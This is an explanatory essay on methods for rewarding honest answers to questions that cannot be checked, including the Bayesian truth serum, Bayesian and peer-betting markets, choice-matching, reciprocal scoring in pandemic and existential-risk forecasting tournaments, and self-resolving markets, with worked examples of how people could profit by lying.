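Cheats can also exploit the geometric mean. In a group of 100, one person who predicts that 0.0001% will say "yes", instead of 58%, raises the score of every "yes" answer by about 0.13. Her own prediction score falls sharply, so this is a bad idea if she has to pay her losses. But if the sponsor pays nothing for a negative score, someone with several accounts can sacrifice one to raise the scores of the others.

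### Who has to be in the crowd

The proof assumes a large group of interchangeable people who have a common prior and whose signals are independent given the true answer. Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 payment schemes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and notes that in public forecasting data, people often start from very different priors.

This can make lying profitable. Suppose a scientist thinks a published claim is false but expects 70% of her colleagues to believe it, while they predict on average that only 53% will. By her own estimates, answering "true" will score +0.28 and answering "false" will score −0.43, so she expects to score higher by endorsing a claim she thinks is wrong.

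*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which adapts the truth serum to training language models, cites two cases from Prelec's paper in which the reward for honesty shrinks towards zero. In the first, people already know how common each opinion is. If a recent poll found that 60% say "yes" and everyone expects the same result again, both answers score zero. In the second, people give the same answer for different reasons, so they learn little about each other from sharing it. If experts and laypeople agree for different reasons, the sponsor can offer "expert, yes" and "layperson, yes" as separate options.

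The group also has to be large enough to test the predictions. In Lehmann's example, a reviewer predicts that one colleague in 16 will recommend a paper, which nobody can check properly with fewer than 16 answers. Later, more complicated versions of the scheme work with as few as two people.

### Telling people that honesty pays

Few survey participants could follow the formula, and most researchers haven't shown it to them. Instead, researchers have told participants that honest answers earn the most, an approach Lehmann calls the intimidation method. The claim is true only if other participants are also honest and the formula's assumptions hold. In at least one study, honest participants would have earned more by lying.

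John, Loewenstein and Prelec used this approach in 2012 to ask more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices, with the rewards going to charity. According to *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025), they told participants only that the method rewarded truth-telling and came from a paper in *Science*. Psychologists who received this message admitted to more of these practices than those who didn't. They had little reason to invent misconduct, so the extra admissions were probably true, but nobody could check them.

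Other researchers asked people about hypothetical donations and compared the answers with what people did when the money was real. In Weaver and Prelec's experiment, participants said how much of their earnings they would give away. In Barrage and Lee's, students voted on whether their group should donate to a public good.

| | Real donation | Hypothetical donation | Hypothetical, with the promise that honesty pays |
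| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of earnings given away | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Share of students voting to donate | 40% | 81% | 66% |

The promise removed nearly all of the exaggeration in the first experiment and about a third of it in the second. In Barrage and Lee's study, warning students that people tend to exaggerate worked equally well.

In the largest test, Frank and colleagues asked 3,854 people online to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Tails made up 43% of reported flips without the truth serum, and 47% among people who were told that an algorithm would measure their honesty and that the top third of scorers would win 50 cents. In a similar experiment with 3,007 people rolling dice, the announcement again reduced cheating. Showing people their scores as they answered did not significantly reduce it further.

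This is good evidence that the announcement works, but hardly any evidence that the formula does. One person's coin flip gives no information about anyone else's, so people who flipped heads should predict the same share of heads as people who flipped tails. If their predictions are right, heads and tails both score zero, and the formula gives nobody a reason to be honest. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of a lie-detecting algorithm could explain the improvement, and that the threat of an angry god might work as well.

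One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments comes closer to testing the formula. Participants said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. The researchers didn't tell them that honesty paid, but showed them their scores after each question. Participants claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on, which suggests they were learning from the scores.

A promise of this kind may also become less effective over time, because people who take many surveys can compare their answers with their earnings. Professional forecasters would have more reason than most to do so.

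### Betting on how many people say yes

*Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) replaces the formula with a bet that people can understand. Participants bet on a contract that pays one cent for each percent of participants who answer "yes", so it is worth 70 cents if 70% do.

1. Everyone answers the question.
2. The sponsor draws a price at random between nothing and a dollar. People who answered "yes" can buy a contract from her at that price, and people who answered "no" can sell her one.
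3. The sponsor trades with one side only if most people on the other side also want to trade.
4. She counts the answers and pays out.

In the running example, someone who saw "yes" values the contract at 58 cents and someone who saw "no" values it at 42. At a price of 50 cents, the "yes" person buys, the "no" person sells, and each expects to make 8 cents. If the true answer is yes, the contract pays 70 cents, so buyers gain 20 cents and sellers lose 20. Since there are more buyers than sellers, the sponsor loses an average of 8 cents per participant.

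A person who saw "yes" but answers "no" can only sell, and she would want at least 58 cents. At that price, honest people who answered "yes" no longer want to buy, so the sponsor cancels the trade and the liar earns nothing. If everybody says "yes", there are no sellers, so nobody earns anything either. There is still an equilibrium in which everyone says "yes" to mean "no", but strangers would struggle to coordinate on it.

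The random price means the sponsor doesn't need to know the prior, but it also makes the rewards small. Only prices between 42 and 58 cents lead to a trade, so the average profit on a dollar contract is 1.3 cents. The sponsor could increase the rewards by drawing prices near 50 cents more often.

A Bayesian market also can't update continuously like an ordinary prediction market. Everyone has to trade at once, because a running count of buyers and sellers would reveal what the contract will pay. The market handles only yes/no questions, so to learn a probability, the sponsor would have to ask whether the chance is at least 10%, at least 20% and so on, preferably asking each question of a different group.

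Baillon advises against using these markets for shameful behaviour, because people tend to underestimate how many others have done the same. The markets also fail with people who consider themselves unusual and expect most others to disagree with them. Baillon and Xu (2021), in *Simple bets to elicit private signals*, propose having people bet on a comparison instead. For example, a guest who liked a hotel could bet that it will be rated higher than a randomly chosen hotel.

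### Making research worth the trouble

Cem Peker worked with Baillon and van der Zee on a simpler version, peer betting, that allows for the effort of finding an answer. The sponsor announces a fixed price equal to the share of "yes" answers that people would expect before doing any research. Saying "yes" is a bet that the share will be higher, and saying "no" is a bet that it will be lower. If everyone gives the same answer, the sponsor cancels all the bets.

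In the running example, the price is 50 cents, and a person who studies the question expects to make 8 cents per dollar of the contract's maximum payout. If studying costs her $1, the maximum payout has to be at least $12.50 to make it worthwhile. If half of the participants guess at random, the final share moves only half as far from 50%, so the maximum payout has to be at least $25. People who expect others to guess therefore have less reason to study the question themselves.

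Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tested peer betting on 210 American students. In each of ten tasks, a student saw two boxes of yellow and blue balls and guessed which one a coin flip had selected. Before guessing, she could see one ball from the selected box if she counted the zeros in a grid of digits. Compared with a flat fee, peer betting made students 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to do the counting, and paying them for correct guesses made them 23 points more likely.

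The researchers explained the payments in full and never said that honesty was the best strategy, so this result is evidence about the incentives themselves, unlike most results for the truth serum. But the task was simple, and the boxes' labels gave students a common starting point that an obscure question wouldn't provide.

In the second experiment, run in Britain during the Covid-19 pandemic, the researchers asked 642 students about eight risky situations, such as standing less than two metres from someone in a queue. In the peer-betting group, the price for each question was the share of the previous week's respondents who had admitted to it. When asked whether something had happened at least once in the past seven days, this group was about 10 percentage points more likely to say "yes" than students paid a flat fee. The gap was 8 or 9 points when the researchers repeated the survey a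 week later with new students. Showing the previous week's figures without the bets made no clear difference.

The first week's increase has another possible explanation. The price came from a flat-fee survey, so a student who thought the bets would make others more candid could profit by saying "yes" whether or not it was true. The second week is better evidence because its price came from students who had also been betting.

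In a separate test, a Bayesian market had no effect on truthful answers compared with a flat fee. Lehmann finds the difference puzzling because the two schemes are so similar, and calls the experimental evidence for this family of methods limited and generally weak.

### Attaching a question that can be checked

Cvitanić, Prelec and two colleagues proposed another approach, choice-matching, in 2019. Each person answers the uncheckable question and a related checkable one. Part of her pay depends on her own answer to the checkable question, and the rest depends on how well others who agreed with her on the uncheckable question answered the checkable one.

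Suppose a council has rejected a congestion charge. The sponsor asks people whether it would have reduced traffic, and how likely traffic is to fall in a nearby city about to introduce one. Believers put that probability at 80% and sceptics at 40%. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a believer expects forecasts like her own to score 0.84 on average and the sceptics' forecasts to score 0.68. If half of her pay is the average score of the group she says she belongs to, claiming to be a sceptic lowers her expected pay by 0.08.

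The checkable question can also be about how others will answer, as in the truth serum. A real event makes the scheme easier to explain, but the sponsor has to find one on which believers and sceptics disagree. If both groups expect the same thing in the nearby city, they lose no money by lying. A believer who thinks many other believers are careless forecasters may also earn more by answering as a sceptic.

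Zawojska and Krawczyk encountered the first problem in Warsaw in 2022. They asked residents how much they would pay for new solar panels and, as the related question, how much of 1,000 zloty they would spend on planting trees. Only 54% thought that enthusiasm for one went with enthusiasm for the other, and 25% thought the opposite. Choice-matching raised the amounts people said they would pay for the panels, but nobody knows whether it made them more accurate. It also made participants feel they understood the survey less well.

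### Honest answers that are wrong

All these schemes are meant to elicit what people honestly believe, which may be false. If 70% of a crowd believes a false news story, but the crowd predicts on average that only 53% will, the false answer scores +0.28 and the sponsor pays the believers for honestly reporting their mistaken opinion.

Promising to reward honest answers doesn't give people knowledge they lack. In a study of American football forecasts, Lee and colleagues told participants that honest answers would be rewarded, but even those who described themselves as extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media pundits.

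The sponsor can sometimes get more out of honest answers than a majority vote would. Suppose the true answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and the evidence for yes is hard to find. If the answer is yes, 45% of people see evidence for it. If the answer is no, 15% see misleading evidence for yes. People who see such evidence value a contract on the share of "yes" answers at about 38 cents, and the others value it at about 27 cents. At a price of 30 cents:

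| | If the true answer is yes | If the true answer is no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who say "yes" | 45% | 15% |
| Majority answer | No | No |
| Buyers' profit | +15 cents | −15 cents |
| Answer given by the side that profits | Yes | No |

*Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) proposes trusting whichever side makes a profit, and finds that this does better than following the majority, both in theory and in an experiment. The truth serum contains the same information, since "yes" is more common than predicted when the "yes" side profits and less common when the "no" side does. But both methods depend on people predicting fairly well how common each opinion is.

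An honest yes or no may also fail to reveal what a person knows. If everyone starts from an 80% chance of yes, a person who gets a "no" signal still puts the chance at about 63%, so she honestly answers "yes", like everyone else, and the sponsor learns nothing. The sponsor would do better to ask whether the chance is above or below 80%.

Asking for exact probabilities doesn't always solve this problem. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an example that can be retold as a murder case. Suppose the cook, the butler or the gardener committed the murder, and each is equally likely to be guilty. One detective has privately ruled out the butler, and another has privately ruled out the gardener. Each honestly reports a 50% chance that the cook did it, although their combined evidence proves it.

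If the sponsor publishes those answers and asks again, the result depends on what each detective assumes about the other. They will reach 100% if they realise they have ruled out different suspects, and stay at 50% if they think they have ruled out the same one. Osipov and Osipov calculate that a pair with beliefs in between could settle at about 69%. The sponsor has paid the detectives only for a number, although they could resolve the case at once by saying whom they had ruled out.

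## Scoring one panel of forecasters against another

In a peer-prediction scheme open to anyone, each forecaster has to guess how careless or ill-informed the others might be. Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, reduces this problem by having the sponsor recruit people with strong forecasting records. The sponsor divides them into two panels that can't communicate. Members of a panel can share evidence and argue, and then each submits a forecast. The sponsor reduces each member's prize in proportion to the square of the distance between her forecast and the other panel's median. If the median is 250,000 deaths, a forecast of 270,000 loses four times as much as one of 260,000.

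The sponsor can pay everyone as soon as both panels finish, even if nobody will ever know the answer. A forecaster who expects the other panel to be accurate has a reason to look for the truth. But paying people for being close to the other panel's forecasts normally moves their reports towards what everyone already knew, so the scheme needs a way to counter this.

### The model and its flat prior

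In Karger and colleagues' model, each forecaster does some research and arrives at a finding, an estimate that is right on average and more precise the harder she works. She tries to keep this total as low as possible:

α × (forecast − truth)² + π × (forecast − average forecast)² + cost of effort

Here α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize for agreeing with others. Her best forecast is a weighted average:

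forecast = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the average forecast) ÷ (α + π)

The model assumes a flat prior, so before doing any research the forecaster considers every possible number equally likely. Her finding is therefore her best estimate of both the truth and what the others will find on average. Both parts of the formula give the same number, so she reports it. She must also care at least a little about the truth. If α were zero, all the forecasters could add 50,000 to their findings, and none would gain by being the only one to stop.

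Forecasters rarely start with a flat prior, and a shared starting estimate brings back the incentive to shade. Suppose they all expect 200,000 deaths before doing any research, and this estimate deserves as much weight as one forecaster's research. A forecaster whose research points to 300,000 should believe 250,000 but expect the others' honest forecasts to average only 225,000. If everyone cares only about the prize and allows for the others' shading, the forecasts return to 200,000.

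Let w be the weight that research deserves compared with the shared estimate, which is 0.5 in this example. An honest forecaster moves a fraction w of the way from the shared estimate to her finding. Adding an informative prior to the model gives an equilibrium in which she moves only this far:

fraction moved = α × w ÷ (α + π × (1 − w))

With a flat prior, w is 1 and the fraction is also 1, so the incentive to shade disappears. If twelve people pool their research, w rises to 12/13, and most of the shading disappears unless the prize dominates:

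| Research points to 300,000; shared estimate is 200,000 | One person's research | Twelve people's pooled research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest forecast | 250,000 | 292,000 |
| The prize matters as much as the truth | 233,000 | 286,000 |
| The prize matters nine times as much | 209,000 | 255,000 |
| Only the prize matters | 200,000 | 200,000 |

The bottom row assumes that people follow the reasoning to its end. A member of a well-informed panel who cares only about money but expects the other panel to be honest would report about 285,000, which is close to her real belief.

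Karger and colleagues conclude from the flat-prior model that a larger prize improves accuracy by encouraging more research. With an informative prior, a larger prize also encourages more shading, so raising the prize could make the forecasts worse.

### Laziness, secrets, shared bias and collusion

Forecasters could also skip the research. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreeing on any of the three answers is an equilibrium. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and that serious work leads everyone to the same number, they have to do it too to win the prize.

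This argument relies on a prize that requires unanimity, which in effect gives Anna a veto. Under the median-based rule that Karger and colleagues recommend for real tournaments, one careful person has little influence. If seven members of a twelve-person panel answer 100 million and five answer 500 million, the median is 100 million. The argument therefore works only if most members of the panel are careful and the other panel expects them to be. In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that many weak forecasters in a tournament would pull the good ones towards a weak answer.

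The proposed remedies for laziness are mostly social. The sponsor can choose panelists who value their reputations, require them to contribute visibly to the panel's discussion, and have outside judges award prizes for the best explanations.

Private information is a problem because a forecaster gains nothing from evidence that the other panel lacks. Suppose she finds a useful article in a language that few people read. If each of the 50 people on the other panel has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With a panel of 12, the chance is 28%. The true risk for the larger panel is probably higher than 0.5%, because people who read the same sources tend to miss the same things. She can safely use the article if the people who find it tell the rest of their panel. Otherwise it won't move the median much, because only about five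 of the 50 would find it.

A forecaster who thinks the other panel is too optimistic has a reason to report an overly optimistic forecast herself. As a safeguard, Karger and colleagues recruit people known to be well calibrated, such as superforecasters, who finished in the top 2% of earlier tournaments. This helps if their skill extends to the question being asked. But if both panels make the same mistake, the scoring rule rewards them for it.

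Friends on opposite panels could agree to report the same number. The sponsor can make this harder by keeping membership anonymous and monitoring discussions. It can also use more than two panels or score people against randomly chosen members of other panels. Anonymity may be hard to maintain among superforecasters because many of them know one another.

### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested whether reciprocal scoring makes people less accurate than scoring them on real outcomes. They asked online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new Covid-19 cases in India. After exclusions, 1,284 participants remained. Participants gave five numbers for each quantity. They thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below the lowest number and a 95% chance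 of falling below the highest.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes based on how close their forecasts were to the outcomes, a method the researchers call Brier scoring. The reciprocal group competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the prizes went to people drawn at random. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and competed on how close their forecasts were to the real outcomes.

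The errors below are relative to the control group's average, in units of its standard deviation, so a lower number is better:

| Group | People | Median error, central forecast | Median error, all five numbers | Median time spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
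| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring on the central forecasts, and both clearly beat the control group. The study could still have missed a modest difference between the two methods. When the comparison uses means instead of medians, Brier scoring is ahead by 0.06, with a margin of error of about 0.13.

The Brier group did better on the full set of five numbers (p = 0.03), but this may partly reflect how the researchers measured error. They added up the squared distances between the outcome and each of the five numbers. A forecaster could do best on that measure by giving the same number five times, so it favours narrow ranges whether or not the evidence justifies them. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two.

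The more important limitation is that participants were trying to match superforecasters, not each other. The instructions described superforecasters as very accurate and told participants that the best way to improve their chances of winning was to be accurate. The superforecasters also had their own reason to forecast the real outcomes. The experiment is good evidence that people will work to match a panel they expect to be right. It doesn't test what would happen if two ordinary panels scored each other, with no real outcome to keep either accurate.

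### Estimating lives saved by pandemic policies

Karger and colleagues had already tried the full two-panel design in the summer of 2020. They recruited two teams of a dozen proven forecasters and asked how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year and the next. The teams then estimated the death toll if the government immediately imposed each of eleven policies, or either of two bundles of policies. The researchers chose this wording to avoid the bias in conditional forecasts. Members worked alone for the first four days of the two-week exercise, then could see their own team's forecasts and use its message board.

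The difference between the baseline and each policy forecast gives the estimated number of lives saved. The baseline allowed for the possibility that the government would adopt the policy later anyway, so it isn't quite a forecast of a world without the policy. The central estimates for 2020 also depend on whether one takes the median of each person's own estimate of lives saved, or subtracts one median death toll from another:

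| Policy | Median estimate of lives saved | Difference between median death tolls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short-term bundle: mask mandate, stay-at-home order and free masks | 48,000 | 48,800 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 | 35,000 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,300 | 23,900 |
| Mask mandate | 20,800 | 30,000 |
| Long-term bundle: closed schools, contact tracing and vaccine prize | 20,000 | 30,000 |
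| Free high-grade masks for everyone | 16,500 | 25,000 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 | 18,200 |
| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 | 20,000 |
| Closing indoor dining | 10,300 | 18,700 |
| Closing universities | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 | 18,300 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 | 12,000 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 | 15,000 |

The forecasters expected the effects of the policies in the short-term bundle to overlap. On the first measure, its three parts would save about 64,800 lives if their separate effects added up, but the forecasters expected the bundle to save 48,000.

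The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. This is encouraging, since wide disagreement would have made the estimates much less useful. But their agreement does not prove the estimates accurate, because the teams had similar backgrounds and read many of the same sources, and the researchers were paying them to agree. Alexander makes the same objection to treating a later match with the best published study as proof of accuracy, since the forecasters could have found that study and copied its results.

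Later research supports part of the ranking. Karger and colleagues cite a study of 114 areas in Europe, which found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures and that strict mask rules were probably more effective than closing schools and universities. Other studies found only weak evidence for contact tracing. The ranking conflicts most clearly with later research on stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters ranked as the best single policy but several studies found unimpressive. Karger and colleagues suggest that their hypothetical order was stricter than most real ones. Alexander thinks the forecasters counted everything such an order would stop, including restaurant meals and gatherings, while the scientists measured only what it added to existing restrictions.

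The panels agreed on how to rank the policies, but their baseline forecasts, which are easier to check, were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 285,000 deaths, with a 75% chance of fewer than 333,000. The actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, with a 95% chance of fewer than 300,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

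After the tournament, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference at about 15%. The most common reason they gave was that they thought their own team's median would be a good guide to the other team's, even if that median was wrong.

### Forecasts to the end of the century

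Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended that every time a sponsor asks for a long-range forecast, she also ask people to predict the other forecasters' answers, a practice they call shadowing. She can score these predictions within days. They warn that the scores are imperfect substitutes for accuracy and should be trusted only if they reduce noise or bias or predict real outcomes.

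The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, used this approach in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, many of whom specialised in nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or artificial intelligence. Forecasts for the years up to 2030 could be scored against real outcomes. Rose Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute that, for later years, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and experts would forecast. The reciprocal score depended on how they predicted the two groups' forecasts.

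Separating the two answers lets a participant state an unusual opinion without lowering her score, but the score then doesn't directly reward thinking carefully about her own forecast. Participants could also earn bonuses for persuasive arguments, but the work was demanding. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant remembered spending about 90 minutes on an initial forecast and waiting more than a week for feedback. Another commenter put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

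The typical expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, compared with 1% for the typical superforecaster. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups differed most on AI. The institute had expected them to converge as they exchanged arguments, but Avital Morris reports that on the most disputed questions they disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning.

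The two pandemic teams had agreed closely two years earlier, but their members were similar and their prizes depended on their own forecasts. The tournament brought together people with different views and didn't pay them to make their own forecasts match. Their forecasts didn't converge, which suggests that the earlier agreement came at least partly from the choice of forecasters or the payment rule, though the two sets of questions were also very different.

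A later project involved more discussion among 22 people who disagreed especially strongly about AI. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely came to understand each other's arguments, but their views barely converged.

Participants in the 2022 tournament who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The medians for AI show how large the difference was:

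| By 2100 | All superforecasters | Best-scoring fifth of superforecasters (16) | All AI experts | Best-scoring fifth of AI experts (5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Higher scores don't necessarily mean that forecasters deserve more trust. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups were equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so they may know what their friends think.

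People who assume that others share their opinions will also score badly if those opinions are extreme. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, though they could still be right about the danger.

### The first questions to resolve

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard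 deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, while experts had given them 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

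Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded that mistake, and a forecaster who knew more about AI than the panel did would have lost money by reporting their own estimate. Suppose one forecaster had put the chance of the Olympiad result at 40% and another at 3%, and the sponsor had scored both against a panel that said 2.3%. The first would have had a squared error of 0.14 and the second almost none. Against the real outcome, the first would have had a squared error of 0.36 and the second 0.94.

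Hadshar cites evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well are also more accurate on short-range questions. But that accuracy gives little reason to prefer the best reciprocal scorers' lower estimates of extinction risk, because the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Many more questions will resolve in 2030, when the institute can check whether the people who best predicted each other's forecasts in 2022 were also better at predicting events eight years away.

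## Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Reciprocal scoring splits the forecasters into two panels, so neither panel's median uses all of their information. A sponsor can instead put everyone in one self-resolving market, which pays earlier traders according to its last forecast. The last trader has seen every earlier forecast, so she is well placed to judge them. But her forecast also determines what everyone else's contracts are worth, and it will never be checked against an outcome.

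### Paying the closing price

In the simplest version, each contract pays the market's closing price. Law professor Michael Abramowicz discussed self-resolving markets in his 2007 book *Predictocracy*.

Suppose the forecast stands at 50% just before trading ends. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule with b at 100, a trader can move it to 99% by buying about 460 "yes" contracts for about $391. Each contract then pays 99 cents, so she makes about $64. She would have made the same profit by moving the forecast to 1%, and she doesn't need to know anything about the question.

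The operator can make manipulation riskier by keeping the closing time secret, as Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams did in their experiment. Other traders then have a chance to move the price back, but they may not want to. Suppose a manipulator has pushed the price to 90%, and everyone knows that the evidence supports 50%. A trader who moves it back to 50% makes about $51 if the price stays there, but loses about $37 if others return it to 90%. She breaks even if the expected closing price is 73%, so to profit she must expect more than two fifths of the correction to last.

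Lehmann calls such a market "a bubble without a fundamental value" and sees no theoretical reason to expect it to work. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams are more hopeful because they expect traders to answer the question as asked. This payment rule allows either result. A chain of markets that ends in a real outcome is safer because the last market pays based on that outcome.

### Stopping at random

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a self-resolving market in which honesty is an equilibrium. It works as follows:

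1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and reports her own, once.
2. After every report, the sponsor ends the market with a small fixed probability, α.
3. The last k traders each receive a flat fee, whatever they reported.
4. The sponsor pays everyone else for how much she improved the forecast, using the final forecast in place of the truth.

If r is the final forecast, the payment in step 4 is

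payoff = b × [r × ln (new probability of yes ÷ old probability of yes) + (1 − r) × ln (new probability of no ÷ old probability of no)]

This payment is a weighted average of what the trader would have received for a yes answer and for a no answer. Srinivasan and colleagues call it a cross-entropy payment, after a standard measure of how badly one probability forecast fits another.

In an ordinary market, the trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% wins $33.6 or loses $51.1, depending on the outcome. If the market instead settles on a final forecast of 80%, she receives 0.8 × 33.6 − 0.2 × 51.1, or $16.7. If the final forecast is 20%, she loses $34.1. She profits only if it is above about 60%. The sponsor could also run the scheme as a market in contracts that each pay the final forecast.

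The contract is therefore the same as in the simplest version, but the last trader can no longer profit from setting its value, because she gets the flat fee. She also didn't know when she reported that she would be last. A trader's report affects her pay only if at least k more people report after her, so she may as well assume that they will.

### Misleading the final trader

If everyone is honest, a trader who thinks the probability is 70% expects the final forecast to average 70%, because she can't predict which way later traders' new information will move it. She therefore expects to earn $8.2, the same as if the market settled on the true outcome.

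An early trader might earn more by lying, because the final trader will see her report and may believe it. Srinivasan and colleagues give an extreme example. A market stands at 50%. The first trader's signal will move her estimate to either 49% or 99%, and the second and last trader has almost no information of her own. Suppose the first trader's estimate is 49%. If she reports this, the forecast barely moves, and with b at 100 she earns about 2 cents. If she reports 99% instead, the second trader will believe her and also report about 99%, and the first trader will earn about $64.

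The lie works because almost all the final trader's information came from the liar. In the running example, suppose a trader saw "yes" when the forecast was 50%, but claims to have seen "no" by reporting 30%:

| Independent signals after hers | Average final forecast she expects after the lie | Average pay for the lie | Average pay for honesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | $8.2 | $8.2 |
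| 1 | 36% | $3.6 | $8.2 |
| 6 | 52% | −$10.3 | $8.2 |
| 45 | 69.7% | −$25.4 | $8.2 |

Each later trader brings their own evidence. The liar really saw "yes", so she expects most of that evidence to support "yes" and move the final forecast away from the number she reported.

A sponsor could prevent this kind of lie by running two separate markets and scoring each against the other's final forecast, so that no trader can influence the forecast that determines her pay. But traders would again be tempted to shade their reports towards the prior, and this temptation fades only as the other market gathers more independent signals. Srinivasan and colleagues prefer a single market because each of the two would contain only half the information.

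### How many later traders it takes

Their first theorem limits how far a trader can expect the final forecast to differ, on average, from her own belief. The limit depends on how much the signals overlap, meaning how hard it is to tell a yes from a no by looking at one signal. For signals that are right 70% of the time,

overlap = 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.917

largest gap = ¼ × (0.7 ÷ 0.3 − 0.3 ÷ 0.7) × 0.917ᵏ ≈ 0.476 × 0.917ᵏ

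where k is the number of later signals. The gap falls below one percentage point when k reaches 45. This is a cautious figure. At a forecast of 50%, the actual gap after 45 later signals is about a third of a point.

The number of later traders needed depends heavily on how accurate their signals are. If each signal is right 90% of the time, 11 are enough. It takes about 460 if each is right only 55% of the time, which may be more realistic for a question that nobody can answer.

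A second theorem asks for far fewer traders, because only a few lies are believable. At a forecast of 50%, an honest trader in the running example can report only 30% or 70%. If she reports 65%, later traders will know that no signal could have led her there, and they can ignore it. To mislead them, she has to claim the opposite of what she saw, which costs her much more than shading by a point. The theorem says that honesty earns strictly more than any lie if

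k > ln [0.847 × 1.905 ÷ (8 × (0.3 × 0.7 × 1.695)²)] ÷ −ln 0.917

Here 0.847 is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), which measures the strength of one signal, 1.905 is the value of the bracket in the previous formula, and 1.695 is the distance between a "yes" and a "no" signal on the same logarithmic scale. The right-hand side is about 5.3, so six later traders should be enough. The formula also gives six if signals are right 55% or 90% of the time.

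However, the proof assumes that all forecasts in this example stay between 30% and 70%, but two "yes" signals are enough to take the forecast to 84.5%. Six later traders are still enough to make honesty the more profitable choice over most of the range, but not near certainty. At a forecast of 99%, a trader who saw "yes" and expects six later signals earns about 21 cents on average by saying so and 24 cents by claiming "no", because the false claim moves the forecast further and six more signals won't fully undo it.

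This happens quickly, since about 14 honest reports typically take the forecast past 99% or below 1%. But lying gains a trader only a few cents, and Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a sponsor has little need for more forecasts once the market is nearly certain. With 45 later signals, honesty remains the best choice until the forecast passes 99.99%.

### Fees, early stops and thin rewards

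To get an average of 100 scored traders plus k unscored ones, the sponsor sets α at 1 ÷ (100 + k). With k at 45, that is about 0.7%. But because the market stops at random, its length varies widely. It has a 27% chance of ending within the first 45 reports, in which case everybody gets the flat fee and the sponsor has paid for a forecast without scoring anyone. With k at 6, the chance that nobody is scored is about 6%.

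The sponsor pays the scored traders at most $69.30 in total, as in an ordinary market that starts at 50% with b at 100, so 100 scored traders will average less than 70 cents each. A flat fee of $5 for each of the last 45 traders would add $225. The sponsor can raise b to make research worthwhile, but later traders will still earn much less than earlier ones because they have less uncertainty to remove. After 20 honest people have reported, the forecast is typically about 99.9% or 0.1%, and the next trader can expect to earn only a few cents from reporting honestly. Yet the final forecast, which determines everyone's pay, will probably come from one of these later traders.

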